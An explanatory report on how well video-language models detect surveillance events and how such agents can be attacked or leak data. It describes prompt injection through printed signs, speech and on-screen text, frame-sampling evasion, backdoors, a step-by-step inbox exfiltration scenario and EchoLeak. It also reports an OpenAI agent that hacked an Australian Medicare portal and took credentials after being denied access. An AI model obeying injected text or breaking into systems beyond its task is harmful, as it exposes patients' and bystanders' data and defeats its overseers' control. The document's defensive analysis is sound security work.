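The model may not report an event even when the frames show it. Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, tested this in March with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model. They cut footage from two standard surveillance collections, ShanghaiTech and CHAD, into clips of one to three seconds. The model had to label each clip as normal or anomalous, and a clip counted as anomalous if any frame showed an unusual event, such as a fight or a theft.

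The main results use three measures. Precision is the share of the model's alerts that were correct, and recall is the share of anomalous clips that it found. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

It reaches 1 only if both are perfect, and it stays low if either is low. A model can't get a good F1 score by raising one very safe alert and ignoring everything else. These are the best results for each collection, along with the results for the same instructions without a list of the events to look for:

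| Footage | Instructions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShanghaiTech | Without a list of events | 100% | 4% | 0.09 |
| ShanghaiTech | With a list of events | 81% | 53% | 0.64 |
| CHAD | Without a list of events | 93% | 2% | 0.04 |
| CHAD | With a list of events | 90% | 34% | 0.48 |

The model labelled almost everything normal without the list, and even with it missed nearly half of the anomalous clips in one collection and two thirds in the other. The problem persisted in CHAD even though its videos have the higher resolution. Longer instructions often produced worse results than medium or short ones.

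Yao and colleagues conclude that the model could see the events but was not confident enough to flag them until someone named them. The large effect of the list fits this explanation, but the list also gave the model information it could not have had otherwise, namely which events the creators of the footage had counted as anomalous. As Yao and colleagues point out, running is normal in a park but suspicious in a restricted area. On either explanation, an operator who wants reliable alerts has to think of the event in advance, and a product advertised as noticing "anything" will probably work best on events its user has listed.

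The study may understate the system's performance in some ways and overstate it in others. It tested one small model, and larger or newer ones may do better. It also judged each clip separately, although a 30-second fight would fill ten three-second clips and give the system ten chances to detect it. With a recall of 53% per clip, missing all ten would be almost impossible if the chances were independent, but they are not, because bad lighting or a blocked view would affect every clip. The best scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried 78 combinations per collection (13 sets of instructions, with and without the list, at three clip lengths), and the combination that scores best on the test footage will usually do less well on new footage.

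Benschop and colleagues found more false alarms using a different method. They had four small open models describe each video in words, and a separate text classifier then chose the label that the description supported. On a collection of real videos labelled as fighting or normal, accuracy ranged from 82% to 86%. The false-positive rate, the share of normal videos mistaken for fights, ranged from 8.5% to 24.5%. Blurring faces to protect privacy lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points and raised the false-positive rate by 2 to 10.5 points. They ran each experiment only once, so small differences between the models may be due to chance. They consider such models promising for simple tasks like detecting fights, but not reliable enough for complex surveillance without supervision.

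### Questions about long recordings

Surveillance tests measure whether a model notices an event. Other benchmarks test whether it can answer questions about a video, which is closer to what an investigator does with stored footage. Video-MME, one of the best known, has 2,700 questions about 900 videos that last from 11 seconds to an hour, according to *VideoMM*. *InternVideo3* (2026) reports a score of 73.8 for its own model, the highest among the models with openly available weights that it compares. It also urges caution about results where a model beats people on a single benchmark.

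A question about a long video may not be hard if the answer depends on a four-minute passage, because the model mainly has to find that passage. *VideoOdyssey* (2026) compares benchmarks by their "certificate length", roughly the amount of continuous footage someone would have to watch to settle the answer. On LVBench, where videos average about an hour, the certificate length is only 4.1 minutes. A good score on LVBench is therefore much better evidence that a system can locate a scene than that it can follow one person through an afternoon. *VideoOdyssey* tests questions that require longer stretches of footage and finds that current models are not good enough at them.

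*DataVista* (October 2026) compares recent models with people. Its videos explain data with animated charts and narration, so they are cleaner than security footage, and the narrator often states the main point.

| | People | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 91.7% | 73.5% | 68.9% |
| Questions about the narrative | 86.8% | 59.4% | 55.9% |

Both models received the complete video with sound, as the people did. They came closest to people in reading values from charts and fell furthest behind in explaining how the parts of a video relate to each other. This weakness would matter to an investigator who asks why two men on a platform began to fight, because the cause may have happened several minutes earlier. The benchmark can't give an error rate for that situation, since chart videos have little in common with station camera footage.

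### Why most alerts can be false

Incidents are rare, and this affects alerts more than most people expect. Suppose a camera system examines 100,000 clips, of which 10 show a real incident. It detects 90% of incidents and raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary clips. The expected numbers are:

- true alerts: 0.90 × 10 = 9
- false alerts: 0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,000

Although the system classifies 99% of clips correctly, only about 9 of every 1,000 alerts are real. Twelve cameras recording ten-second clips would produce about 1,000 alerts in a little less than a day. A guard who spent 30 seconds on each alert would need more than eight hours, a full shift, to check them all. She would see more than 100 false alerts for every real one, and might reasonably start dismissing alerts quickly.

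Benschop and colleagues measured false-alarm rates much higher than 1%. At 8.5%, the same footage would produce about 8,500 false alerts, and at 24.5%, about 24,500. The rate would probably be lower on footage from real cameras, because much of it shows empty corridors and people walking, which are easier to classify than the ordinary scenes in a collection built around fights. But the rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one ordinary clip in 11,000, for true alerts to be as common as false ones in the example.

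The 81% precision that Yao and colleagues measured on ShanghaiTech does not contradict this. Researchers choose test footage because it contains incidents, and precision falls as incidents become rarer, even if the model behaves the same way. To interpret a precision figure, a buyer therefore needs to know how common incidents were in the test.

A second check can greatly reduce false alerts. If a video-language model rejected 95% of the false alerts and kept 95% of the true ones, the guard would have about 50 false alerts and 8 or 9 true ones to review. NVIDIA's *How Real-Time Video Alert Systems Detect and Notify Operators Across Camera Networks* promotes verification for this reason. The improvement depends on the two systems making different mistakes. If poor light makes a shiny object look like a gun to the detector, the model that reviews the clip may make the same mistake. Verification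 also discards some real incidents, about one in 20 of those the detector found in this example.

Operators can instead make the system less sensitive, which reduces false alarms but misses more incidents. The right balance depends on the consequences of each error. A false alert about rubbish wastes a minute of a manager's time, but a missed fall could leave a hospital patient on the floor for hours, and a false alert about a gun can send armed officers towards a child.

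### From a false alarm to armed police

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, 16, was outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice with a bag of crisps. The school's gun-detection system, Omnilert, flagged the bag as a possible weapon. Allen told The Banner, a Maryland news outlet, that several police officers arrived, pointed their guns at him and ordered him to the ground. They handcuffed and searched him and found only the empty bag.

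Accounts of the case do not mention an LLM, though they do not expressly rule one out. The Banner describes software that searches frames from 7,000 school cameras for people and the objects around them, which fits an older type of object detector. The case is not evidence of how often video-language models make such mistakes, but it is good evidence of what can follow from a false alert, whatever software produces it.

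School safety officials reviewed the alert and quickly determined that there was no weapon, according to Tsui and Sottile in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*. Campus Safety Magazine's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School* (2025) attributes the handcuffing to miscommunication among administrators after the alert. The state's inspector general for education later found that 15 people had received the notification, 10 of them from the county police, according to The Banner. A more accurate second model might have rejected the image, but the human reviewers had already done so, and that did not stop the police response.

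Omnilert and the school system both said the technology had worked as intended. That is defensible if its only purpose is to flag possible guns for a person to review, but it poorly describes the whole system, which includes everyone who receives the alert and the means of withdrawing it. An Omnilert spokesperson said the lighting and other problems with the image made the bag look like a gun. Allen disagreed when the police showed him the picture.

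The inspector general also reported that the system had produced thousands of alerts since the district bought it in 2023, and that fewer than 1% required a call to the police. This is close to the proportion calculated above, though partly by coincidence. The other alerts weren't necessarily all false alarms, because some may have had a valid cause that didn't require police, such as a toy gun. But staff still had to screen out at least 99 alerts for every one that required police, and a single failure in that process led to a pupil being handcuffed.

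Allen is Black, and his family and others said the system was racially biased. The inspector general concluded that it was not, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. One false alert can't settle the question. Researchers would need to compare how often the system raises false alerts for pupils of different races under similar conditions.

An LLM could also make the decision that people handled badly at Kenwood. *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (2024) examines whether LLMs recommend calling the police about footage from home cameras. The paper discusses Amazon's Ring doorbells, whose owners post clips of 30 seconds or less on a neighbourhood platform, usually about crime or safety. Amazon had said it was exploring LLMs for new products, including Astro, a home robot that its marketing shows reporting break-ins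 to security firms and the police.

The study examines norm inconsistency, in which a model applies different standards to similar situations. This is a separate problem from failing to see what is in the video. A model might correctly describe a man trying a door handle at night and still not know whether he is a burglar or a neighbour at the wrong house. Whether to call the police depends on how much risk of a wrongful stop people will accept, but the model should give the same answer for two clips of the same behaviour. The tests by Yao and colleagues and by Benschop and colleagues would not reveal this inconsistency, because they score only whether the model recognised the event.

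## How can a video agent be deceived?

An outsider can influence a video agent just by walking past the camera or uploading a clip, whereas influencing an agent that reads text requires getting a document or message to it.

An attacker may want the agent to miss an event, report one that did not happen, or give an answer the attacker has chosen to a question about the footage. The consequences depend on where the agent is used. In the last column below, a platform uses it to check a moderation queue, the list of uploaded clips waiting for a decision under its rules.

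| Attacker's goal | Hospital ward | Street | Moderation queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event goes unreported | Nobody comes when a patient falls | A break-in raises no alert | A violent clip stays online |
| The agent reports a false event | Nurses rush to a patient who is fine while another waits | Police stop someone harmless | The platform removes a genuine news report |
| A question gets a chosen answer | An inquiry hears that a nurse never entered the room | A detective looks for the wrong car | A reviewer reads that a real assault was staged |

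An attacker can achieve some of these goals more simply, for example by phoning the police to report a false emergency. An answer chosen by the attacker may be harder to notice than a false alert, because people ask an agent about footage so that they don't have to watch it.

### In front of the lens or inside the file

A physical attack changes the scene before the camera records it. The attacker doesn't need access to a computer, but the change has to work whatever the camera's distance, angle and lighting. A file-based attack changes the recording afterwards. An attacker who can access the file can alter any frame and the soundtrack.

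People who upload clips to a platform always have access to the file, because they made it. To get the same access to a live station camera's footage, an attacker would have to break into the camera, the network or the recorder, and could then probably delete or replace the footage without deceiving the agent. File-based experiments are therefore most relevant to moderation and to clips that the public sends to the police, while physical experiments are more relevant to live monitoring.

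| Channel | In front of the lens | By editing the file |
|---|---|---|
| Visible text | Yes, on anything the camera can read | Yes, including subtitles |
| Speech | Possible if the camera records sound | Yes |
| Content between sampled frames | A short event can fall there by chance | Yes |
| Small pixel changes | Hard, because the camera would have to capture them intact | Yes |
| Exhausting the system | Sometimes, through visible text | Yes |
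| Poisoned training data | Only to set off behaviour planted earlier | Only to set off behaviour planted earlier |

Small pixel changes that a viewer would hardly notice can alter what a model computes from the picture. *CAVALRY-V* (2025) develops such changes for video-language models, and *SoundBreak* (2026) makes comparable changes to the soundtrack alone.

*A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) describes poisoning as teaching a model a hidden response to a trigger, then presenting the trigger when the model is in use. In a video, the trigger could be an object in the scene or an edit to the file, but the attacker would first need access to the training data or the model. The survey covers language models in general, so it doesn't show how well this works on video.

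Some attacks exhaust a system's computing time. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) points out that the answer can stay the same during such an attack, so an operator who monitors only accuracy would not notice. In *VidDoS* (2026), altered videos made Video-LLaVA, an open model, write about 463 tokens in reply to a question that normally took 31. If one clip in ten took ten times as long as usual to process, a system would handle only about half as many clips, and genuine alerts would be delayed. A cap on answer length, such as the 100 tokens in NVIDIA's performance test, would limit this particular attack. An attacker doesn't always need access to the video file. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies text in a robot's surroundings that makes its model reason for longer and respond late.

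### Printed text seen through smart glasses

The most detailed physical test used smart glasses, whose wearers may ask a model what is in front of them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*, printed misleading text, placed it in real indoor scenes and took more than 200 photographs through a pair of Meta glasses. They asked 12 vision-language models questions that a wearer would be likely to ask. The attacker knew the kind of scene but not the exact question. An attack counted as successful only if the model gave the attacker's answer without attributing it to the text, so a model that reported a suspicious sign counted as having resisted the attack.

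The paper's headline success rates are up to 96% for digitally edited images and up to 60% for photographs. These are probably averages over several tasks, because some rates for single tasks were higher. The table gives results from photographs for five of the models:

| Model | Refused to describe the scene | Gave the wrong exit direction | Called a hazard safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
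| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 23% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 0% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet | 31% | 0% | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4% | 54% | 0% |

No model in the table resisted all three attacks. Gemini 3 Flash never called a hazard safe, but in 92% of cases in another task, it followed a printed instruction to describe a person negatively. A buyer who tested it only on hazards would miss this weakness.

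Each percentage appears to come from about 26 photographs. Even 26 successes in 26 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 89%. Li and colleagues chose the most effective texts in digital trials before printing any, so a less prepared attacker would probably do worse.

Distance made the largest difference. The attack's success rate against Qwen3-VL-235B fell from 67% at one metre to 29% at two and a half, and against GPT-4o from 26% to zero. Security cameras are usually further from people than that, which should make the attack harder. But these distances don't apply directly to security cameras, because the attack's range depends on the lens and on how large the text appears in the picture.

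These were also still photographs. A video agent may see the text in some frames and an unobstructed scene in others. In the surgical tests by Zhang and colleagues, text shown only briefly usually did less damage than text shown throughout. A sign that passes the camera quickly may therefore have less effect than one fixed to a wall.

### Speech and text added to recordings

Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, edited video files instead. They added a synthetic voice or on-screen text that promoted a wrong answer, and compared how often models gave that answer with and without the addition. The comparison is necessary because a model sometimes picks the attacker's answer by mistake. These are results on WorldSense, a set of multiple-choice questions about videos with sound:

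| Model | No attack | Added speech | Added on-screen text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 18% | 61% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 10% | 43% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 10% | 32% | 41% |

On a second benchmark, MMA-Bench, the attack almost never worked on the two Gemini models. When the question was about what the video showed, added speech produced the attacker's answer in less than 1% of cases, and on-screen text in less than 3%. One likely reason is that speech in a WorldSense video may legitimately contain the answer, whereas a voice calling a visible cat a horse gives a model little reason to change its answer. The attacks on WorldSense also stated one of the listed answers, so the attacker had to know the question. A thief caught on surveillance footage can't know what a detective will later ask about it, but the question in content moderation is easier to guess because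 it is always some version of whether the clip breaks the rules.

Chen and Ghadiyaram tested that case with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and a collection of harmful YouTube videos. Adding a spoken claim that the video was safe reduced the share that the model labelled harmful from 26% to 8%. This result should be read with caution, because the model missed about three quarters of the videos even without the attack and would be of little use as a moderator. The same speech also made the model less likely to label harmless videos as harmful, so it apparently pushed all answers towards "harmless" rather than concealing anything in particular.

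A person listening to the clips would have noticed the effective attacks. Sixteen volunteers rated recordings with the added voice at different volumes. When the voice was so quiet that they missed it in 77% of ratings, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gave the attacker's answer in 22% of cases, compared with 18% when the voice was muted. When the voice was loud enough for everyone to notice, the model did so in 55% of cases. However, loudness offers little protection if the operator uses the agent in place of a human listener.

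In those tests the attacker promoted a false answer. *Erase the Injected Region* (Hong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead tested instructions unrelated to the video, which is closer to prompt injection in a letter or web page. The attacker could not see the user's question. The smaller of two Qwen2.5-Omni versions followed the inserted instruction at least partly in 29% of cases, and the larger did so in 19%.

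The success rate understates the harm, because the inserted text also made answers worse when the model did not obey it. Without an attack, the smaller version answered 38% of the users' questions correctly. Under attack, its accuracy dropped to 20%. It would have dropped only to about 27% if the model had obeyed in a random 29% of cases and answered the rest as usual. After Hong and colleagues trained the models to ignore such insertions, the success rate was close to zero, but they did not adapt their attacks to the defence, which a determined attacker would do.

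### Events the model never mentions

An attacker may be able to hide an event from a video model by keeping it out of the frames that the model samples. Cao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, inserted violent, criminal or pornographic clips into 200 ordinary videos and asked five open models directly whether the video contained such material. In one condition, the clip was short enough to fall between sampled frames. The models answered no in 91% to 100% of cases on average, depending on the type of content, although a human viewer could see the clip plainly.

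Sparse sampling only partly explains the omissions. In two other conditions the material was visible in every frame, and the models still answered no in 76% to 98% of cases on average. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the models compressing each frame and then giving more weight to language than to the picture. Sampling more frames alone would therefore not solve the problem with these models. This also means the omission rates reflect both the attack and the models' ordinary weakness at recognising such scenes.

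A correct "yes" was not always useful either. When a model had noticed the material and the researchers asked for details, it did not give the right time in any of the nine published examples. In several, it gave a time after the end of the video. An investigator who went to the stated minute would find nothing and might conclude that the alert was false.

Some systems instead choose the frames that seem most relevant to the question, which should help them find a short event. In *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2025) found that altered files could defeat this selection as well. Average success rates ranged from 84% to 97% on six open models. In one test, re-encoding the video at a lower resolution cut the success rate from 94% to 46%.

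### Do the results carry over to systems in use?

Evidence is mixed on whether attacks that work on edited images work as well in real scenes. Li and colleagues found that the success rate fell from a maximum of 96% to 60%. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a benchmark of 99 vision-language models in which misleading text lowered accuracy by 26% on average, and digitally added text had much the same effect as handwriting. The two findings are compatible if the benchmark's handwriting was easy to read, since the text in Li and colleagues' tests became less legible with distance. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) also concludes that the weakness persists under realistic physical conditions. Digital tests of visible text therefore give a reasonable warning but probably overstate the success rate. Small pixel changes are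 less likely to survive in real scenes, given how much reducing the resolution weakened the altered files.

Commercial models were often harder to deceive than open ones, but not reliably so. In the photographs from smart glasses, GPT and Claude models were generally deceived less often than Gemini and the larger Qwen models, but Llama 3.2 11B, a small open model, also had low deception rates. Models that are better at reading or listening can be easier to deceive. GPT-4o called a hazard safe in 62% of attacked photographs, compared with 8% for its smaller version, GPT-4o mini. PandaGPT, an older open model, hardly reacted to added speech, which Chen and Ghadiyaram attribute to its poor understanding of speech. The two studies by Cao and colleagues did not include commercial models, so their very high deception rates can't be applied to products that use commercial models.

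Nearly all these experiments tested one model answering one question. A complete system has more parts, and they can help or hurt the attacker depending on his goal. In the design where a detector proposes alerts and a video-language model checks them, a false alert has to get past both, but a real event disappears if either one fails. Suppose that an attack has a 20% chance of fooling the detector and a 30% chance of fooling the model, independently. A false alert would then succeed with a probability of

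0.2 × 0.3 = 6%,

whereas a real event would go unreported with a probability of

1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 44%.

A system that raises an alert when either part detects something would have the opposite strengths. An operator therefore has to decide which failure matters more before adding a second check.

Stored captions could make an attack last longer. If a video-language model copies misleading text from a sign into its caption, the agent may retrieve that caption for every later question about that place, even after the sign is gone. But the sign has no effect if the caption leaves it out or the search never retrieves the caption. None of the experiments above measured this.

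More sensors help only if the attacker can't reach them all and the model gives enough weight to the untouched ones. Chen and Ghadiyaram found that speech and on-screen text promoting the same wrong answer were usually more effective together than separately. On MMA-Bench questions about the picture, the combination misled Qwen2.5-Omni-7B in 83% of cases, compared with 24% for speech alone and 50% for text alone. In a simulated robot test, the same model received images from two cameras and a spoken instruction, and had to choose among ten tasks. It chose correctly in 90% of 200 trials without an attack. It chose the attacker's task in 25% of trials when the researchers added a competing voice, and in 70% when they also added text to one camera's image, even though it still had the second camera's image and the original instruction. The test measured only the model's choices, because the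 robot did not carry out any of the tasks.

The survey *Agentic AI Security* (October 2025) still treated injection through video as a potential weakness of future agents. The experiments described here used benchmark questions, stored clips and staged photographs, and none involved an attack on a video agent in everyday use. Operators might not notice such an attack, because an event that the agent fails to report leaves no alert to investigate. They would discover it only if someone watched the footage or a victim complained.

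## How can patient records and camera footage leak through agents?

An attacker may be able to make an agent send out private data using the agent's own valid permissions, without breaking into the system that stores the data. This can happen if the agent can read the data, takes in material written by outsiders and can send information out. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Unlike the attacks on advice and orders described earlier, this kind of attack can leak data while the agent's answers stay correct.

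### A leak through a clinic inbox

Suppose a GP practice uses an agent to sort its email. The agent files hospital letters, answers routine queries and drafts referrals, so the practice has let it open any registered patient's record and send messages. A leak could happen like this:

1. **Arrival.** An attacker emails what looks like an ordinary letter from a private clinic. It includes a passage aimed at the agent.
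2. **Reading.** The agent opens the letter to decide where to file it, so the passage enters the model's input.
3. **Fetching.** The model treats the passage as a request and asks for a patient's record. The record system checks whether the agent may open it, finds that it may, and returns the contents.
4. **Sending.** The model puts details from the record into a reply. The mail system checks whether the agent may send email, and sends it.
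5. **Afterwards.** The log shows that the agent opened a record and answered a letter, as it does hundreds of times a day.

Nobody stole a password, and every permission check worked as designed. The checks identify which account is making a request, but not whose instructions led to it. A caller could deceive a receptionist into making the same disclosure, but the receptionist might wonder why a clinic needs the mental health history of a patient it has never treated.

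Removing the agent's ability to read outside letters, open records or send replies would stop this leak, but the practice would find that difficult because the agent needs all three to do its job. How much could leak depends mainly on which records the agent can open. Restricting it to the record of the patient named in a letter could reduce the leak from thousands of histories to one.

Attackers can also try repeatedly at little cost. If each letter had only a 1% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 100 letters worked would be

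1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Each failed letter would give staff another chance to notice the attack, though only if someone reads the letters or the agent reports them.

Agents can also leak earlier conversations and their own standing instructions. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment in which instructions planted on a web page extracted a user's earlier conversations with an agent. They also cite a study of ten models in which an attack spread over several turns raised the average success rate for extracting the standing instructions from 17.7% to 86.2%. Leaking these instructions doesn't harm patients if they contain only rules about tone and format, but if a developer has put a database password in them, whoever extracts them may be able to open the database directly.

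### EchoLeak, and why a GP cited it

In January 2025, the security research group Aim Labs reported to Microsoft that an outsider could extract private data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works across a user's email and office documents. The flaw became known as EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* reports that a single email from someone without an account was enough, and that the attack got past several of Microsoft's protections, including a filter meant to detect prompt injection.

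Willison had already seen similar attacks in about a dozen products. In the pattern he describes, the model puts private data into a link, which sends it to the attacker when the user clicks. EchoLeak needed no click, so training staff to avoid suspicious links would not have prevented it. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports that EchoLeak's severity score is 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical.

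Microsoft said that it had fixed the EchoLeak flaw and that no customers were affected. The Hacker News reported no evidence of malicious use. EchoLeak shows that the attack worked on a finished product with protections in place, but not that anyone lost data.

In *Prompt injection attacks*, Richard Armitage (2025), a British GP, uses the case to warn his profession. He notes that general practices hold medical histories, mental health data, prescriptions and safeguarding information about people at risk of abuse or neglect. Practices are also beginning to use agents to process incoming letters about patients. Armitage argues that a successful attack could expose a practice's entire database.

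That would require the agent to have access to the whole database, and EchoLeak was a flaw in an office assistant, not in a patient record system. But the comparison is fair, because a practice has to accept letters from hospitals, private clinics, schools and patients. Blocking email from unknown senders would do more harm at a practice than in an office, since a message blocked at a practice might contain a cancer diagnosis.

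### The flaw in MyChart

An agent can also attack a health system from outside, without permission to use it. It then exploits a weakness in the system's own software, so a hospital could be vulnerable even if it used no agents.

According to PYMNTS's *Epic’s AI Security Test Exposes Untraceable Patient Data Access*, the health-record company Epic wanted to know how attackers might use freely available AI agents to reach confidential records. It looked for weaknesses with Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model skilled at finding security flaws. Epic found that some configurations of MyChart, its patient portal, could let someone view records without leaving an entry in the audit trail, which logs who opened each record and when.

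Infobae's *Una IA de Anthropic descubre fallas en un sistema de salud* (2026) reported in October that Epic had halted most new product development to fix its security flaws. Judy Faulkner, Epic's founder and chief executive, said the pause covered hundreds of projects and the security work would take about six more weeks. A day later, a spokesperson said the development schedule had not changed since August, so the extent of the disruption is unclear.

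Infobae reports that neither Faulkner nor the company said that anyone had attacked Epic or taken data. MyChart handles more than 320 million records across the United States, but that is not the number exposed. Only some configurations had the flaw. Stirling Martin, Epic's security chief, did not say whether an intruder could also have changed records, and SC Media's *Epic pauses product development amid cybersecurity concerns* says the exact nature of the flaws remains undisclosed.

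The test was defensive, but an attacker could use a similar model to search for the same flaws. Becker's Hospital Review summarised a May report by Quest Diagnostics, an American laboratory company, and Health-ISAC, which shares security information among healthcare providers. The report said that people with little security training had used Mythos to produce working attacks overnight. Anthropic restricted the model to vetted organisations, but the report warned that similar tools could become freely available. Hospitals would then have less time to patch a flaw before someone exploited it.

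### The Medicare portal in Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a health agency's website, although nobody had asked it to. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), one task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. The model was supposed to use published statistics.

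An OpenAI agent visited a reporting service to get statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said it hacked the portal after the site denied it access to certain information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. According to an OpenAI email quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the model found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through its public interface, without an account or password.

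OpenAI's review found that its models had also visited three other Australian sites. IT-Online gives the company's account of what they obtained:

| Site | What the models obtained |
|---|---|
| Medicare statistics portal | Internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics; the model also ran commands and wrote files |
| New South Wales crime statistics bureau | Application settings, operational logs and website metadata |
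| Victorian Department of Health | Reporting settings and aggregate survey statistics, by means of an exposed access key |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Aggregate statistics that were apparently public; attempts to bypass access controls failed |

OpenAI says its models did not access any individual's medical or crime records. Australian ministers called the Medicare data non-sensitive and the impact relatively minor. Aggregate statistics, such as total spending on a medicine, usually reveal nothing about a particular patient. The credential theft could have been more serious if the credentials had given access to other systems.

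The accounts of the incident changed. OpenAI said in its first email, on 10 September, that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but on 28 September it said the model had retrieved some. Marles had described the activity on the other three sites as "entirely normal". OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had hacked a New South Wales government website in June and accessed old non-public data, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*.

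The portal incident differed from an EchoLeak-style attack because no outsider deceived the agent and the agent had no permission to read the files. OpenAI faced an error by its own model, while the Australian government faced an intrusion. Even if a medical practice protected its inbox agent perfectly, a similar flaw in its website would still expose it to an agent like this one.

### What searchable footage adds

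Recorded video has always been sensitive, but its volume gives the people in it some protection. A network of 200 cameras records 4,800 hours of footage a day. Anyone trying to track one woman through it would need to know roughly where and when to look, or spend weeks watching.

A video agent makes this much easier. A user can type "woman in a green coat with a pushchair", and the matching clips from all the cameras, in time order, show her route. Repeating the search over several weeks could reveal where she lives, when she is out and which clinic she attends. The user doesn't need her name or facial recognition. A single clip of her unlocking a front door or getting into a car may be enough to identify her.

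The stored captions also make the data easier to steal because they are much smaller than the video. NVIDIA's performance test limited captions to about 75 words for every ten seconds of footage. With that limit, one camera would produce at most 648,000 words a day, or roughly 4 megabytes of plain text. A day of video at a typical 2 megabits per second would take up about 21.6 gigabytes, more than 5,000 times as much. A day of captions from all 200 cameras would fit in less than a gigabyte. An operator who deletes old footage but keeps the captions still has a written record of what people did.

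Searches will sometimes follow the wrong person. If each match between two cameras were correct 90% of the time, independently of the others, all six matches in a route would be correct only about 53% of the time. Such errors weaken the route as evidence in court, but they do less to protect a stalker's victim, because the stalker may need only one correct match near the victim's home. They could also lead police to someone who merely owns a similar coat.

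An agent that handles camera footage can also have the trifecta, since a passer-by can hold text up to a camera and the agent may be able to send clips. The experiments in the previous section tested whether such text changes a model's answers, but not whether it makes an agent send footage to a stranger. If the agent can send alerts only to a fixed list of guards, the attacker would also need access to one of the guards' accounts.

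The documented cases are more ordinary and involve Flock Safety, an American company whose cameras read number plates and record video for police forces and businesses. In December 2025, *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet*, by the news site 404 Media, reported that at least 60 of the company's cameras could be viewed online without a password. These cameras can automatically zoom in on people and follow them. The reporters watched live video of themselves, and anyone who found the pages could download stored footage. Flock attributed the exposure to a configuration error on a small number of devices.

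The other case involved someone with a valid login. In May 2025, 404 Media reported that a Texas sheriff's office had searched more than 83,000 Flock cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. Records later published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, showed that his deputies had also opened a death investigation concerning the fetus. Neither case depended on an LLM agent, but plain-language search would let the same people look for someone whose number plate they don't know.

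### Lost data and missing logs

A hospital can't reverse a disclosure the way it can cancel a wrong order caught before the patient takes the drug, because whoever received the data may have copied it. A patient can't change a leaked diagnosis of HIV or history of abuse the way a bank can replace a stolen card number, and a genetic result also reveals something about her relatives. Someone whose daily route has leaked might have to move house.

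A hospital can use a log to work out whom to warn after a leak, though the log can't undo the leak. Suppose an intruder could have opened 10,000 records. If a reliable log shows that he opened 40, the hospital can contact those 40 patients. Without a log, the hospital can't tell whether he opened none, all 10,000, or some number in between, so it has to choose between frightening thousands of people who may be unaffected and leaving some victims unaware that a blackmailer has their records.

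The MyChart finding matters even though nobody has reported a theft, because an audit trail that fails to record an intrusion looks the same as one from a system nobody broke into. Hospitals may find traces elsewhere, such as in network logs, but the audit trail alone can't show that no one used the flaw.

The most useful records of the Australian intrusion belonged to OpenAI, which notified the government and met with it, as a criminal attacker would not have done. The intrusion took place on 19 June, Australian time, and OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, and staff first saw the message about a day and a half later. According to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Thủ tướng Australia cảnh cáo OpenAI sau vụ thâm nhập dữ liệu*, Australian authorities could not be sure of everything the agent had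 done until a technical meeting with OpenAI on 22 September.

Even good records take time to search. The News International reports that OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to examine 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data. OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations and expected to find more.

A log of valid access may also fail to reveal a leak. In the clinic example, the audit trail would show that the agent opened a patient's record, but the entry would not link it to the attacker's letter. Investigators would also need to know what the agent had read just before and what it sent afterwards. The Texas search became known because Flock's system records a reason for each search, and the officer had entered the abortion as the reason.

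## Are the stakes higher than for a chat model?

The common claim that failures matter more in an agent than in a chat model combines two claims. The first is that an agent is easier to manipulate into doing something harmful, and the second is that a manipulated or mistaken agent does more damage. Most comparisons support the first claim, but the measured effect ranges from about 2 percentage points to more than 50. Whether the second is true depends mainly on what barriers there are between the agent's output and the person it could hurt.

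### The same model with and without tools

A fair test of the first claim gives the same model the same harmful requests in chat and with tools. Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4o in *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, trying ten requests three times each. In chat, the model refused all 30 times. Inside OpenHands, an open-source agent that operates a web browser, it refused 16 times and completed the harmful task 10 times.

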